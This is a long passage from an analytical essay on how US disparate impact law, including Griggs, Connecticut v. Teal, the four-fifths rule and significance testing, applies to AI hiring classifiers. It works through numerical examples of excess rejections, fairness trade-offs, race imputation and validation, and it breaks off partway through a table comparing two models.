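One objection is that correlation does not prove causation. People who already have cancer may get more X-rays because they are ill, so a link between the two need not mean that X-rays cause cancer. Zatz replies that such reverse causation is very unlikely when people have a characteristic from birth and it rarely changes. Earning a diploma, for example, cannot change a person's race. He is more cautious about religion, because education might lead someone to change it.

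Inherited disadvantage is a harder case for Zatz. If a Black applicant has little money because his parents and grandparents faced discrimination, he was harmed because of their race, and one can doubt whether he was also harmed because of his own. Zatz thinks it "roughly right" to say that he was, but admits that this raises difficult questions. The issue matters a good deal for classifiers, because family wealth influences addresses, schools and credit records.

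Douglas Laycock, a law professor, criticised statistical proof of discrimination for assuming that Black and white Americans would have the same skills and preferences if employers treated them fairly, which ignores the effects of slavery and segregation. Zatz replies that this criticism only shows that race made the difference before the applicant reached the employer. That is a good answer to a disparate treatment claim, but not to a claim of status causation.

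A disparity doesn't have to originate in discrimination for disparate impact law to apply. In Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977), the Supreme Court applied Griggs to minimum height and weight rules for prison guards, although discrimination isn't why women are shorter than men on average. Britain's Supreme Court likewise held in Essop v. Home Office (2017) that claimants need not explain why a practice disadvantages their group. People can also bring a claim even if they could have met the requirement with more effort. A federal appeals court let women challenge a police fitness test that most of them could have passed with enough training. If a man can pass without training and a woman can't, her sex still affects what she has to do to get the job.

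This makes status causation very broad, because almost any disparity too large to be chance will count, whatever produced it. In the screening example, status causation exists whether supervisors underrated B's good workers or B really has fewer applicants who can do the job. Zatz accepts this because he separates whether someone suffered an injury from whether the employer is responsible for it. The business necessity and less discriminatory alternative steps deal with responsibility. On his account, then, courts must rely almost entirely on those two steps to distinguish a classifier trained on biased labels from an accurate one.

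His theory also explains why testing the model cannot show an applicant whether she suffered this kind of injury, although it can help in a dispute about names. She cannot submit the résumé she would have had if she had grown up in group A.

### Counting the excess rejections

The screening example assumes that the company can pass as many applicants as it likes, so B could have passed at A's rate without anyone in A losing a place. On that assumption, 100 of B's 800 rejections were excess, and each rejected member had an average chance of 12.5% of being one of the 100.

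Now suppose that the recruiter has time for only 500 people. Both groups cannot pass at 30%, since that would take 600 places. Equal rates would give each group 250 places, so B's excess falls to 50 and the average chance to 6.25%, although the classifier and its decisions are the same. With the number of places fixed, 50 members of A also hold places that would have gone to members of B under equal rates.

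The right figure depends on what the company would have done otherwise. The first calculation fits a fixed score that anyone may reach, and the second fits a shortlist of fixed length. Judge Easterbrook's promotion example, on which Zatz relies, had a fixed number of places. With 100 promotions for 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 15 of the 150 Black applicants should have won one, but only 10 did. Five of the 140 passed over, or about 3.6%, had therefore lost a promotion.

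A third possibility is to ask what would have happened without the classifier. If the company had filled its 500 places by lottery, every applicant would have had a 25% chance. About 200 of the 800 rejected members of B would then have passed, while about 150 of the 200 who did pass would have missed out, so B would have gained 50 places, as before. Each rejected member of B would have had a 25% chance of passing under the lottery, but the chance that their group made the difference is 6.25%. Zatz's theory concerns whether group membership made the difference. The same distinction applies in Griggs, where abolishing the diploma rule removed an obstacle for 88 of every 100 Black men, but also for 66 of every 100 white men.

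A court can still order an employer to stop using a practice. The Court's ruling in Griggs was of this kind, and nobody needed to know which men would have graduated. But to award back pay, the wages someone would have earned without the violation, a court has to decide who gets it.

Assume for simplicity that everyone who passes the classifier gets a job, and that each lost job cost $8,000 in wages. If every rejected member of B had to prove that she was more likely than not to have passed, all 800 would lose and the company would pay nothing. If the court paid all 800 in full, the company would owe $6.4 million for $800,000 of harm. If the court divided the $800,000 equally, each would get $1,000. The company would then pay the right total, but 700 people would receive money for jobs they would never have had, and the 100 who lost jobs would get an eighth of what they were owed. If there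 were only 500 places, the total would fall to $400,000 and each share to $500.

Under Zatz's theory, equal shares are defensible only because nobody can identify the workers who would have lacked a diploma regardless of race. If a court could identify such a Black worker in Griggs, he writes, it is hard to see why that worker should receive relief. If the purpose of the law is to improve the position of B as a whole, who receives the money matters less, and a court might do better to spend it on hiring or training.

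### Connecticut v. Teal

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court had to choose between protecting individuals and protecting groups. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency had served provisionally as supervisors for almost two years, but they had to pass a written test to keep the post. All four failed and sued. Of the 48 Black candidates who took the test, 26 passed (54.2%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (79.5%), an impact ratio of 0.68.

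More than a year later, and about a month before trial, the state made its promotions. It considered work record, recommendations and seniority, and then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, though the state disputed that description. It promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white candidates, or 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates who had taken the test. The state argued that a process that had favoured Black candidates overall could not have discriminated against them.

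The Court rejected this "bottom-line" defence by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote that the statute's principal focus was "the protection of the individual employee", and that treating some employees well does not permit an employer to discriminate against others of the same race. He relied partly on Manhart, which held that fairness to women as a class did not justify unfairness to individual women. Promoting 11 other people did not undo Teal's exclusion by the test, so the state would have to show that the test was job-related.

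Justice Powell's dissent attacked this reasoning. He agreed that Title VII aims to protect individuals, but argued that Teal had not shown that anyone discriminated against her individually. Her evidence compared two groups. If she could use group figures to raise an inference of discrimination, he saw no reason why the state could not rebut it with group figures of its own.

Zatz's account supplies the answer that Brennan's opinion lacked. The pass rates suggest that some of the 22 Black candidates who failed did so because of their race. The promotion rates describe what happened afterwards to the 26 who passed, so they are not evidence of why the 22 failed.

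The number of people harmed can be estimated. At the white pass rate, about 38 Black candidates would have passed, so about 12 of the 22 failures, or 55%, were excess. Each of the 22, taken alone, was therefore slightly more likely than not to have failed because of race. But if the comparison is the combined pass rate for Black and white candidates, 75.6%, the excess is about 10 and the chance drops to 47%. In a dispute over an individual remedy, the choice of comparison could decide whether a claimant meets the usual civil standard of proof. The white rate seems the better comparison here, because the state set a pass mark and did not limit how many could reach it.

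Teal limits what a company can do about a biased classifier. Suppose the recruiter notices that only 200 members of B passed the classifier, compared with 300 of A, and compensates by hiring 60 from each group, so that 6% of each group's applicants get a job. Under Teal, the 800 rejected members of B can still challenge the classifier, and the company still has to prove business necessity. The recruiter's adjustment helped only people who had already passed, not the 100 (or 50) whom the classifier wrongly rejected. Favouring members of B because of their group would also expose the company to disparate treatment claims from members of A.

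Employers that balance their overall results get some practical protection. Under the federal guidelines in force when the Court decided Teal, agencies would not usually take enforcement action over one component of a process if the total result showed no adverse impact. But the agencies described this as a matter of their own discretion, and individuals could still sue.

### Individuals or groups

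The rival account starts from a 1976 essay by the legal scholar Owen Fiss, *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause*. Fiss was writing about the Constitution rather than Title VII. He argued that courts should ask whether a practice worsens the position of a group that has long been at the bottom of society and has little political power to change this, with Black Americans as his main example. Lawyers call the broader tradition anti-subordination. On this view, Duke Power's diploma rule was wrong because it helped to keep Black workers in the worst jobs, and it is beside the point which of them would have graduated from better schools. (Others see disparate impact merely as a way of catching intentional discrimination that is hard to prove.)

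Passages in Griggs support both readings. Burger wrote of headwinds for "minority groups" and of practices that "freeze" the results of past discrimination, which resembles Fiss's view. But he also wrote that Title VII forbids preferences for any group, "minority or majority", which is hard to reconcile with a law meant to raise the position of particular groups.

Teal is the better test because the two readings predict different results. If the injury is to the group, Black candidates suffered none, since they were promoted at 1.7 times the white rate, and the state should have won. Many civil rights advocates at the time drew that conclusion and saw the decision as a threat to disparate impact law, even though the Black employees had won. Zatz's reading both predicts and explains the actual outcome.

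A defender of the group reading can fairly reply that the state made its promotions after Teal sued. If balancing one round of promotions were a complete defence, an employer could keep an unnecessary test indefinitely, offset its effect whenever a trial approached, and go back to excluding Black candidates afterwards. Someone who cared only about the long-run position of Black workers might therefore want courts to strike down the test itself. This argument supports the result in Teal, but it does not explain the Court's reasoning, which relied on what the test had done to individuals.

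The 1991 Act also fits Zatz's reading fairly well. He imagines an employer that dismisses 1,000 people, 600 women and 400 men, from a workforce that was half female. It dismisses 500 for low seniority, split equally between the sexes, and 500 for poor attendance, of whom 350 are women. A theory concerned only with the number of women employed would treat the two criteria alike, since reinstating a woman from either list would narrow the gap equally. Under the Act, the women must challenge the attendance rule, and a court could not cure the violation by changing the seniority formula. If the employer would have dismissed 500 people for attendance in any case, 100 of the 350 women on that list (29%) were in excess of an equal split. Those 100 would be only 17% of all 600 dismissed women. Focusing on a particular practice therefore narrows the group that contains the women who were harmed, although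 it still cannot identify them individually.

Zatz also uses this to explain why the Act lets claimants challenge a whole process when its elements cannot be separated, even though Teal does not let employers defend a process by its overall result. A disparity in the overall result shows that status made a difference somewhere, but status may still have affected some people when the overall result is even. The argument is persuasive, but the Act is weaker evidence for his theory than Teal is. Congress took the particular-practice requirement from Wards Cove, a pro-employer decision, as part of a political compromise, and may have had no theory of injury in mind.

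The group reading explains remedies better. An order to abolish the diploma rule helps every excluded worker, including the three-quarters of excluded Black workers who, by Zatz's arithmetic, would have lacked a diploma regardless of race. The court also doesn't have to imagine how each applicant's life would have gone if she had belonged to another group. But Zatz has the stronger case on the questions that Teal and the 1991 Act resolved.

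A classifier can still hide the kind of offsetting that Teal forbids. Suppose a model gives weight to commute distance, which counts against members of B, and to a language skill that more of them have. The two effects cancel out, and the model passes 250 applicants from each group. If the company had applied the two criteria as separate pass-or-fail stages, applicants excluded by the commute rule could have challenged that rule on its own. But a model combines its inputs into one score, often inseparably, so a court may treat it as a single practice, which here has no disparate impact. Some members of B may still have been rejected because of where segregation led them to live, but the selection rates give them no basis for a claim.

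## Measuring a classifier's disparity in court

A court has to decide which applicants to count before it can compare selection rates. Suppose the job in the screening example is nursing, that 750 of A's applicants and 400 of B's hold a nursing licence, and that the classifier passes only licence holders. Counting all 2,000 applicants the classifier scored would then include people who couldn't lawfully do the job. Among licence holders, the selection rates are 40% for A (300 of 750) and 50% for B (200 of 400), so B has no complaint about the classifier. But if the qualification were a diploma that the job doesn't need, as in Griggs, counting only diploma holders would hide the exclusion that the court is supposed to examine.

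Recruitment affects the comparison too. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies share rules called the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these rules, a group's low selection rate may not count against an employer if a special recruiting drive brought in applicants unlike the group's usual ones (EEOC, 1978). An employer who discouraged members of a group from applying can face action over a smaller gap in selection rates than usual.

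### The two usual tests

The four-fifths rule also comes from the Guidelines. If a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of disparate impact. The classifier in the screening example has an impact ratio of 0.67, so it fails the four-fifths rule.

The ratio measures how big a gap is but ignores how many people were involved. A significance test deals with that by working out how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The usual version for two selection rates is

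z = (a − b) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n) ],

where a and b are the two groups' selection rates, m and n are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. The bottom half is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by luck. Here p is 25% and the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, so the ten-point gap is about 5.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about once in four million tries.

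Judges have mostly preferred tests of statistical significance to the four-fifths rule, according to Scherer, King and Mrkonich in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*. In Hazelwood School District v. United States (1977), the Supreme Court suggested in a footnote that a shortfall of more than "two or three standard deviations" made it doubtful that hiring was race-neutral. Lower courts have since more often used a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, which chance alone would exceed 5% of the time. In 1989, a Wisconsin state commission held that failing the four-fifths rule creates no presumption of discrimination and that more reliable tests exist, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's digest of decisions.

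The tests can disagree. If 100,000 people apply from each group and the classifier passes 30% of A and 29.5% of B, the impact ratio is 0.98, close to parity, yet the gap is statistically significant at 2.4 standard errors. Some courts have therefore wanted the gap to be large as well as statistically significant. But in Ricci, the Supreme Court remarked in passing that a prima facie case needs a significant disparity "and nothing more". Scherer and his co-authors think this will be a problem for employers with a lot of data, and they want courts to replace fixed significance thresholds with a flexible test of reasonableness.

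### Fifty small employers and one model

Small employers have the opposite problem. Suppose a company gets 20 applicants from each group and its classifier passes 6 from A and 4 from B. The selection rates are still 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio is still 0.67, but the gap is now only about 0.7 standard errors. If the ten passes were assigned at random among the 40 applicants, the split would be at least as uneven as 6–4 about 72% of the time.

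Disparity claims based on small samples tend to fail. *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim*, the law firm Constangy's account of a man's challenge to a promotion process, quotes a judge who found his sample too small to support his claim. The Wisconsin digest includes a similar failed claim that was based on two job postings.

The four-fifths rule would flag the small company, but it would also flag many innocent ones. Suppose a model passes 25% of each group in the long run. Among employers with 20 applicants from each group, chance alone would put one group's pass rate below four fifths of the other's about 65% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* finds that the rule misses many real cases and wrongly flags a substantial fraction of fair practices. The Guidelines make an exception for gaps that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant.

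If an employer selects 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another, it needs about 145 applicants from each group before the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors. If 20 people from each group apply each year, that takes more than seven years.

Now suppose that fifty such employers use the same vendor's model. Together they have 1,000 applicants from each group and pass 300 from A and 200 from B, as in the screening example. No single employer's figures would convince a court, but the combined figures make chance a very unlikely explanation for the gap. When an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines allow agencies to consider the effect of the same procedure "in similar circumstances elsewhere", provided that the other employers used it in the same manner. A rejected applicant could therefore try to rely on the other 49 employers' results, if she could obtain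 them.

Adding up the totals across employers can mislead. Suppose one employer passes half of its applicants and another passes a tenth, and neither treats the groups differently. If the first gets 800 applicants from A and 200 from B, and the second gets the reverse, the combined selection rates are 42% for A and 18% for B. The whole gap comes from where people applied. A careful expert would compare the groups within each employer and then combine the results. In the example of the fifty employers, each passes ten people and would be expected to pass about five from B, but passes four. The combined shortfall of fifty people is about 5.1 standard errors, after allowing for chance at each employer, so the disparity is still statistically significant.

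The strength of the statistical evidence also depends on whether the fifty employers received applications from different people. If the same 40 people had applied to all fifty and the vendor had reused their scores, as pymetrics did for 330 days, the model would have made only 40 separate decisions. The evidence would be no stronger than that from one employer, although each rejected person would have lost fifty chances of a job.

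### Kim and Eisler's case for algorithms

A claimant must also identify a "particular employment practice" and show that it caused the disparity. This requirement has often defeated claims about human decisions, as in Wal-Mart v. Dukes, where thousands of managers had used their own discretion in different ways. Kim and Eisler disagree with most of the scholarship on the subject. They argue that a classifier removes most of this difficulty, so disparate impact law works better for algorithms than for the people it was designed to regulate.

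The argument relies on three properties of algorithms. An algorithm is consistent because it applies the same criteria with the same weights to everyone, while a manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on mood or the time of day. Language models add some randomness, but the pattern across many applicants is stable enough to test. An algorithm is also replicable, since an expert can rerun it with the same or altered inputs and try out alternatives. Finally, it is "flat", meaning it is a single process with one set of weights, unlike a manager's mixture of stated criteria, hidden bias, office culture and emotion. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court described a vendor's screening system as a "unified policy".

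Kim and Eisler argue convincingly that a claimant doesn't need to see inside a complex model, because disparate impact law looks at results, as it does when a manager makes the decision and nobody can see inside his head. She can run the model on a population, compare the groups, and establish a prima facie case without explaining the model's weights.

Causation is a little harder to prove. In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court called for "robust causality" to protect defendants from liability for racial disparities "they did not create". Rerunning the model can prove that the difference in selection rates came from the model rather than a later interview. But a company whose model accurately reflects different base rates might reply that it did not create the disparity, since the difference existed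 before anyone applied. That reply is hard to reconcile with Griggs, where segregated schools had created the gap in diplomas and the employer still had to justify its rule. The argument fits better as part of the employer's justification.

Kim and Eisler's argument seems to fit the case law well for a fixed model that rejects people automatically, but many systems change over time or don't reject people automatically.

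Suppose the company in the screening example retrained its model every month for ten months, and each version scored 100 applicants from each group, passing 30 from A and 20 from B. The gap for each version is 1.6 standard errors, so no version fails the usual test on its own, but the gap across all ten is 5.2 standard errors, as before. To use the combined figure, the claimant would have to persuade a court that the practice is the company's whole method of training and screening. Her argument is strong if the company kept the same target, inputs and threshold throughout, and weaker if it changed them halfway. If the company has deleted an old version, nobody can rerun it.

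Customers may also configure the same model differently. The earlier model based on address and schooling gave applicants scores of 21%, 25% or 29%. An employer with a threshold of 20% passes everybody, so its impact ratio is 1. At 22%, 96% of A and 36% of B pass, a ratio of 0.38. At 26%, the figures are 64% and 4%, a ratio of 0.06. The model has no impact ratio until somebody chooses a threshold. If the fifty employers chose different thresholds, each could object that the others had used the model differently. The objection would be stronger if the vendor, like pymetrics, had trained a separate model for each client.

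Human judgement makes a classifier's disparity harder to measure. Banks and colleagues expect AI and human decisions to become so intertwined that they are difficult or impossible to separate. If a recruiter sees the scores but is free to ignore them, an expert can rerun the model but can't reproduce the recruiter's decisions. The claimant may be able to challenge the whole process as inseparable, but she must then rely on the same noisy evidence as in an ordinary case about human discretion. She is better off where the classifier rejects people before the recruiter sees them, as in the screening example, because she can measure that stage separately and, under Teal, challenge it separately.

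Kim and Eisler also limit their claim to disparities in which one protected group does worse than another, so it does not cover people whose only common trait is that every model rejects them.

### Pauline Kim's objection

Pauline Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, had argued almost the opposite, that applying existing disparate impact doctrine mechanically would miss the real sources of bias in data-driven decisions. Courts developed the doctrine for tests that were supposed to measure workers' abilities, so they focused on whether a test measured something the job required. A model trained on whatever data are available need not measure any ability. It may rely on a correlation between some pattern of social media activity and good performance that no one can explain.

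If "job-related" means only that a score correlates with an outcome at work, every trained model is job-related by construction, which makes the employer's defence too easy. Pauline Kim wanted courts to ask what the correlation means and whether it reflects a cause that will still hold for future applicants. She proposed treating the problem as "classification bias", her term for using any system of scoring or ranking workers that deepens inequality or puts a protected group at a disadvantage. She argued that Title VII, read closely, already prohibits it.

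Most of her objection concerns what happens after the prima facie case, while Kim and Eisler are most convincing on the prima facie case. They do expect algorithms to help claimants later on, because a company that cannot explain its model will struggle to prove that it needs the model. That depends on how much explanation courts demand, since a company can defend a model it doesn't understand if a good correlation is enough.

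### Why there may be no single disparity

Everything so far has compared selection rates, but a classifier can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this is often unavoidable. Her identity is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is a group's base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of applicants passed by the model who would do the job well. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of good workers the model rejects, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants it passes.

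The identity follows from counting people. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 50% of applicants in the first group and 30% in the second are qualified. In both groups, 80% of the applicants its model selects are qualified (a PPV of 0.8), and the model rejects 20% of qualified applicants (an FNR of 0.2).

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 500 | 300 |
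| Of these, pass | 400 | 240 |
| Would not do it well | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, pass | 100 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 20% | 8.6% |

In the first group, 400 of the 500 good workers pass. Four out of five people who pass must be good workers, so 100 of the 500 unsuitable applicants also pass, or 20%. In the second group, 240 of the 300 good workers pass, along with 60 of the 700 unsuitable applicants, or about 8.6%. A recruiter can trust a pass equally for both groups, and a good worker has the same chance of passing in both. But an unsuitable applicant from the first group is more than twice as likely to pass as one from the second, and the impact ratio is 0.6.

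Unless the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes, developers can equalise the false positive rates only by letting the positive predictive value or the false negative rate differ between groups. Even a model that makes no mistakes will select the groups at different rates if their base rates differ. Suppose the employer knows exactly who would do the job well and passes 400 people from each group to equalise the selection rates. All 400 from the first group can be good workers, but the second group has only 300 good workers, so a quarter of those it passes will be unsuitable.

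Chouldechova was writing about predictions of reoffending, where a false positive harms the person being assessed. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

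American employment law has largely avoided this choice by using selection rates. In Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody (1975), the Supreme Court asked whether a test selected applicants in a racial pattern "significantly different" from that of the pool. The four-fifths rule also compares selection rates, and Hazelwood compared the number of people hired with the number expected. The Supreme Court has never treated unequal false positive rates as a prima facie case under Title VII. Selection rates are more practical because an employer knows whom it rejected but seldom learns how they would have performed. However, a perfect model and a model trained on biased labels can have the same selection rates, as in the two versions of the screening example, and so be indistinguishable at the prima facie stage.

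In lending, the disparity may be in the price of the loan. Kim and Eisler cite research finding that Latino and Black borrowers paid roughly 0.05 to 0.08 percentage points more interest on home loans, or about $150 to $240 a year on a $300,000 loan. An impact ratio based on approvals would not detect this difference.

### When nobody recorded the applicants' race

All these measures require someone to know which group each applicant belongs to. Kim and Eisler think missing information, rather than bad law, explains why so few cases have succeeded. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, or which of several algorithms harmed them. Even those who know see only their own result, not the selection rates.

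Under the Guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect each sex and the main racial and ethnic groups. If an employer lacks this data and has unusually few members of a group in the job, federal agencies may infer a disparate impact. Applicants can still decline to state their race, as about 60% of those in the pymetrics records did.

These records may soon lose their legal basis. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes plans to rescind the Guidelines' record-keeping rules and interpretive provisions. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has sent the proposed rescission of the Guidelines to the White House for review. Existing requirements stay in force until the agency completes the process. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) separately proposed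 to end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and certain other organisations give the government demographic figures on their workforces. That proposal does not affect the applicant records kept under the Guidelines (DirectEmployers, 2026).

Judges already prefer significance tests to the four-fifths rule, so losing the rule would probably change little in court. It would matter more to lose the applicant records, because a claimant needs them to run either test. The EEO reports are a poor substitute because they count only an employer's workers, not the applicants it rejected.

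Analysts who lack this information can estimate race from surnames and addresses. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has used to examine car loans. The method starts with the racial make-up of people who share a person's surname, then adjusts for where the person lives. Suppose three quarters of the people with an applicant's surname belong to B, so the odds that she does are 3 to 1. If members of B are twice as likely as members of A to live in her neighbourhood, the odds become 6 to 1, or an 86% chance. This calculation assumes that surname and address are independent within each group.

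Such estimates are still error-prone. Dasanaike's best result with voters' names was 84.7% accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues could not reliably predict the race of many patients even when they added medical records to names and addresses.

Mistakes in assigning people to groups make a disparity look smaller if they are unrelated to who passes. Suppose an analyst puts 15% of each group in the screening example into the wrong group. The measured selection rates become 28.5% and 21.5%, the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.75, and the gap shrinks from 5.2 standard errors to 3.6. If the analyst misclassifies more than about 22% of each group, the ratio rises above four fifths and no longer triggers a warning.

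But mistakes about group membership are often correlated with who passes, because a classifier may use the same facts as the analyst. The model based on address and schooling, with its threshold at 22%, has a true impact ratio of 0.38. An analyst who assigns everyone in one part of the city to B and everyone else to A misclassifies a fifth of the applicants. Of the 1,000 people in that area, 320 pass, and everyone outside it passes, so the measured ratio is 0.32 and the disparity looks worse than it is. If the analyst instead counts each resident of the area as 80% B and 20% A, and everyone else as 20% B and 80% A, the measured ratio is 0.53 and the disparity looks milder than it is. The analyst can't tell which way an estimate errs without knowing how the classifier uses addresses, and a claimant at this stage usually has no access to the classifier.

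## When predictive accuracy justifies the disparity, and the search for a less exclusionary model

Once a claimant from group B has proved that the classifier passes 30% of A and 20% of B, the company can still win by showing business necessity, meaning that the classifier is job-related and needed. Its obvious argument is that the classifier is accurate. Duke Power could not argue this because it had never checked whether its tests predicted anything. A company with a classifier usually can, because its developers chose an outcome and fitted a model to it, so they had evidence that the model predicted the outcome before anyone sued.

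### How employers validate a test

An employer validates a test by showing that it measures or predicts something the job requires. In Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody, a North Carolina paper mill used general ability tests to select people for skilled jobs. Four months before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study comparing 105 employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. Scores and rankings correlated in some job groups but not others.

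The Supreme Court found the study inadequate. The supervisors had ranked workers by who did a better job, with no stated criteria, so nobody could tell what they had judged. The workers were experienced and mostly near the top of the promotion ladder, while the test takers were new applicants. Only four of the 105 workers were Black. The Court added that even if a test is job-related, the claimant can show that another method would serve the employer's purpose without a similar racial effect.

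Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, employers can validate a test in three ways. Content validity means the test is a sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist. Construct validity means the test measures a characteristic, such as physical stamina, that the employer has shown to matter in the job. Criterion-related validity, the natural route for a classifier, can rest on statistics alone. Test scores must predict or correlate with some measure of job performance, generally at the 0.05 level of significance.

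With enough data, even a very weak correlation between a model's scores and job performance is statistically significant. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With n employees, the threshold for significance is about 1.96/√n, which is 0.19 for the 105 workers in Albemarle and 0.02 for 10,000 workers. A score with a correlation of 0.02 accounts for 0.04% of the variation in performance. Scherer and colleagues would instead ask whether the employer had analysed the job properly and built the model around its essential functions.

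The Justice Department favours a much weaker test, under which a practice is unlawful only if it suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, but its opinion does not bind courts.

### Why a classifier tends to pass

Barocas and Selbst argued that the defence would protect most classifiers. Courts and the Guidelines allow practices that predict job performance, and data mining is a way to find such predictions. They wrote that Title VII "would appear to bless its use" unless a claimant has a practical way to show that a correlation is spurious. This holds even if the correlation results from past prejudice or flawed records.

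Validation can be circular when the labels are biased. In the earlier example, 300 people in each group would do the job well, but the model passes only 200 from B because it reproduces supervisors' biased ratings. If the company validated the model against those same ratings, it would find no mistakes. A fairer model that passed all 300 capable people in each group would appear to make 100 mistakes in 2,000 decisions, all about members of B, so an employer who relied on this validation would choose the biased model.

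Under Albemarle, the claimant may be able to respond by challenging the target. The supervisors' rankings in that case failed because nobody knew what they measured, and under the Guidelines employers should examine such ratings for bias. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) likewise note in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a claimant can challenge the company's data or its choice of target, whatever the model's accuracy. The pymetrics models look vulnerable to such a challenge because their labels recorded who held a job rather than who did it well. But a claimant who alleges that supervisors underrated members of B needs an independent measure of performance, which most jobs lack.

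### Correlation without an explanation

Grimmelmann, a law professor, and Westreich, an epidemiologist, considered a harder case, in which nobody disputes the target or the data. Their *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017) is a fictional judgment from a state populated by animals, where American federal law applies. A police department trains a model on its personnel files to predict officers' scores on a respected performance index. The model never receives an applicant's species, but after adopting it the department hires almost only carnivores. No one can explain why the model works. For instance, an applicant who prefers one particular pop song may score 1.8 points higher than an otherwise identical applicant who prefers another.

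The judgment uses four officers to represent the data:

| Officer | Diet | Performance index | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

Scores correlate with performance at about 0.45, which would be respectable for a hiring test. But each officer's score is just the average performance of officers with the same diet, so it can't distinguish better officers from worse ones within either the carnivores or the herbivores. With the department's pass mark of 120, Bert gets a job and Charles does not, although Charles is the better officer.

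The fictional court rules that the department must explain the correlation as well as demonstrate it. Running speed would be easy to defend, since faster officers catch more suspects. The department would also have to explain how a taste in music relates to the job, perhaps through motivation to exercise. The court places this burden on the department because the department has the data and the model, and it rejects trade secrecy as an excuse. The standard comes partly from 1997 guidance by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. A variable in a credit score had to have both a statistical and an understandable relationship to repayment to avoid further scrutiny.

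The earlier model based on address and schooling has the same defect as the police model, because its inputs reveal only group membership. Yet across all 2,000 people, its scores correlate with recorded success at about 0.08, or 3.8 standard errors from zero, so it easily meets the 0.05 threshold. An expert could expose the defect by calculating the correlation separately within A and B, where it is zero. This check is easier than a full causal explanation and may be more reliable, because a lawyer can invent a plausible story for almost any input. But it requires knowing each person's group, and a model that relies partly on group membership and partly on real ability would pass it.

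No court has to follow a fictional judgment, and this one openly rejects the part of the Guidelines that accepts statistics alone. Kim and Eisler reach a similar result from existing law. They think an employer that has to prove necessity must defend the model's particular inputs and weights. But a judge who follows the Guidelines could accept a strong correlation instead.

Lending provides some evidence that an explanation requirement can work. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders check their models. Reviewers commonly ask whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. A former regulator described lists that mark variables green if they are easy to defend, yellow if they need further analysis and red if the lender bans them. Such a list is harder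 to imagine for a model like pymetrics's, whose inputs are thousands of small actions in online games.

### When better prediction widens the gap

A good explanation doesn't help the claimant if the model measures a real difference in base rates. Banks and colleagues argue that this is the biggest difference between AI and the cases that shaped the law. Duke Power's diploma rule kept out people who could do the job, Black workers most of all, so abolishing it reduced both error and exclusion. A more accurate model, however, can reduce error while increasing exclusion.

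In the screening example, suppose the base rates really are 30% for A and 20% for B. Picking 250 people from each group by lottery would give an impact ratio of 1, but only 62.5% of the decisions would be right. A perfect model would get every decision right but lower the impact ratio to 0.67.

More accuracy can also narrow a gap. In the earlier example of employers who screened by university, employers with better information would have found the capable people they missed, most of whom were in B. The effect depends on whether the old method created a difference between the groups or hid one. Banks and colleagues claim only that disparities may grow as models improve. That claim is right, and it undermines the assumption that a large disparity means something has gone wrong.

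Some lenders already use base rates to justify disparities. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that their institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and considers a model low-risk if it does not widen the historical gap between groups. An engineer cited the higher observed default rate of Black borrowers as one business justification for a disparity. If courts accept this reasoning, the claimant has to rely on the last step of the test and show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

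### A second model that is equally accurate

This step rarely helped claimants challenging a manager's judgement because, as Kim and Eisler point out, nobody can redesign how a person thinks. With a classifier, an expert can remove an input, retrain on more representative data or try a simpler model, and then measure the difference.

The expert has a good chance of finding something because of model multiplicity, the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but decide differently about individuals. Suppose again that 300 applicants in each group would do the job well, and compare the company's model with a second one:

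| | Company's model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A who pass | 300 | 270 |
| Of these, would do the job well | 210 | 195 |
| Correct decisions about A | 820 | 820 |
| Members of B who pass | 200 | 230 |
| Of these, would do the job well | 140 | 155 |
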